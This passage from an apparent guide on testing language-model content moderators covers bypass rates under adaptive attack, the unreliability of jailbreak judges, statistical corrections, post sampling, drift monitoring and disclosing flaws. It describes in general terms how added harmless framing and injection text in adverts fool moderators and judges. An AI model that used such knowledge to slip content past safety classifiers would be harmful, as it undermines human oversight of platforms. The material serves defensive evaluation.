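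Testers should report the share of posts that pass within the allowed attempts. If they get 30 of 50 posts through with up to 200 attempts each, the rate is 60%, even if thousands of other attempts failed. Somebody also has to read the 30 posts and confirm that they still break the rules, because a tester may have gotten a threat through only by making it milder.

### What each result allows

Attacks meant to get a post approved make a moderator's approvals less reliable but not its flags, so a moderator that fails an attack test may still be good enough to remove posts. One that flags too many acceptable posts may still be useful for choosing which posts people review.

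| Result | Consequence for release |
|---|---|
| Low clean recall | The moderator can flag posts, but its approval shouldn't exempt a post from other checks |
| Many wrong flags on ordinary posts | It can send posts to review but not remove them |
| Low bypass rate on familiar attacks, high on withheld ones | Treat it as unprotected against new attacks and don't let it approve adverts alone |
| Many wrong flags on posts that resemble attacks | An alarm can trigger a second check, but not a removal or a penalty |
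| Recall falls as harmless text is added | Score posts in parts or limit their length, then repeat the test |
| Adaptive testers succeed within the allowed attempts | Hold posts from that type of attacker for another check before approval |

The limits depend on how serious each mistake is. A bypass rate of 5% might be acceptable for comments but not for adverts, where a miss was fifty times as serious in the earlier example. The operator should compare the limit with the worse end of the confidence interval, not the measured rate. Even if none of 75 test attacks succeeds, the true bypass rate could still be above 1%.

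### Checking the judge

All these tests depend on knowing which posts break the rules. People label slowly, so teams often use another model, called a *judge*, to label test posts or to confirm that an attacked post is still harmful. The judge does the same task as the moderator, so it can make the same mistakes.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 chatbot answers. Three language models found 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97%, though about one in six of its flags was wrong. A team that used the weakest judge to look for its moderator's misses would conclude that there were hardly any.

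Gao then added harmless framing to answers that each judge had correctly flagged, and the language models changed between 57% and 100% of those verdicts. The classifier changed only 3.4%, but an attack that used its internal workings succeeded on 21 of 30 answers. Two people checked 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed and concluded that all were still harmful. They initially disagreed on five, in two cases because the added text had misled one of them too. The three language models were small, and Gao hadn't tuned their instructions, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

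Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on chatbot answers produced under attack for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Four widely used judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The researchers had labelled only answers that a fifth judge had called harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals, so the four judges would score better on a complete set. But an operator most needs a judge to be right about the answers that remained. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

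A poor judge can also reverse a comparison between chatbots. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score the same answers from two chatbots. OpenAI's moderation model, which flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, made the newer chatbot look more than twice as vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The HarmBench classifier made it look less vulnerable (1.9% against 4.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. One person's labels showed hardly any difference. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state what counts as harmful, check the judge on a small labelled sample, and report its instructions, version and cutoff.

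If the judge's error rates are known, the operator can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of harmful posts, *q*₁ the share of harmful posts that the judge flags and *q*₀ the share of harmless posts that it clears. The share it flags overall is *p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

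Gao's figures imply that the best of the three language models flagged about 65% of harmful answers and cleared about 87% of harmless ones. If that model flagged 15% of a sample of approved posts, the estimated share of harmful posts, corrected for its errors, would be (0.15 − 0.13) / (0.65 − 0.13), or about 4%. If it cleared 86% of harmless posts instead of 87%, the estimate would be about 2%. A one-point error in that rate therefore halves the estimate, and Schwinn and colleagues found that such rates change with the attack and the type of content. When violations are rare, people should label the sample instead.

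### Reviewing approved posts

Once the moderator is live, people can check it most directly by reviewing a random sample of the posts it approves. If they find no violations among *n* posts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true violation rate among approved posts is about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* comes from medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients and no recorded side effects. The rule works because a rate of 3/*n* would produce a sample with no violations only about 5% of the time.

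Finding no misses in a sample of 300 approved posts puts the upper limit on the miss rate among approved posts at about 1%. On a platform that approves a million posts a day, that limit allows up to 10,000 misses daily. If one approved post in 500 breaks the rules, more than half of all 300-post samples will contain no misses. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires a sample of 3,000 posts with no misses, which takes 25 hours to read at 30 seconds per post.

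The same medical guidance includes checking how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. Here, if reviewers miss one violation in five, the limit for 300 posts rises from 1% to 1.25%. The limit is also much higher for small groups. If only 50 of the 300 posts are in Hindi, finding no violations among them rules out only rates above about 6%.

A random sample will rarely catch a small campaign. The operator should take a second sample from the posts most likely to hide an attack, such as long posts, adverts with long linked pages, and approved posts that set off the injection detector. The operator should record the two samples separately, because only the random one can be used to estimate the overall miss rate. For posts in the second sample, rerunning the moderator without the suspicious text shows whether that text changed the verdict.

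### Sudden changes and repeat tests

Scores can give an earlier warning than reviewers. On a site with 10,000 posts an hour, of which the moderator normally flags 1,000, chance alone would usually move the count by less than 60, so a drop to 850 is worth investigating. Real traffic varies more than that, so the count should be compared with the same hour in earlier weeks. Fifty approved scam posts would be too few to notice in the hourly total, but they might stand out if the software groups posts by account or linked site. The share of posts for which the moderator returns no verdict is also worth monitoring.

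Scores may change for reasons other than an attack, such as a news event or an update by the vendor. Running the same few hundred test posts every day helps to tell these causes apart. If the test posts' scores change, the moderator has changed, and if they don't, people are probably posting different things. Language models sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so the operator needs a week or two of results to learn the normal variation.

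Any change to the model or policy calls for running the full set of tests again. Newer models aren't always better at catching attacks. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 90.5% for the older GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Rewording a rule can also change verdicts on posts the new wording wasn't meant to affect.

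Saving the verdict on every test post is worthwhile because comparing two versions post by post can detect much smaller changes than comparing overall rates. Suppose a new version misses 24 of 600 harmful posts that the old one caught, and catches 10 that the old one missed. Recall has fallen by only 2.3 points, which would be well within the margin of error if the versions had been tested on different posts. But if the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time. Kanwat compared overall rates, which is partly why the test couldn't rule out a five-point loss of recall after training. Reducing that margin to two points without post-by-post comparison would take about 4,800 harmful texts for each version.

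### Reporting a flaw

An operator who finds an attack that works on a bought or downloaded model should tell its maker, since other sites probably use the same model. A useful report gives the model's version and settings, the threshold, the number of posts tested, and the results with and without the attack text. The operator should send the examples to the maker privately.

Researchers differ on when to publish. Kanwat warned the makers first but set no waiting period, because a blog post had already described the attack in September. Yang and colleagues submitted their paper before warning the makers. An operator has less reason to publish quickly, and in the meantime can protect its own site by no longer automatically approving the affected kind of post. The maker of a hosted service can fix it for everyone at once, but a downloaded guard stays vulnerable until each operator installs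 the new version, which may take a long time.
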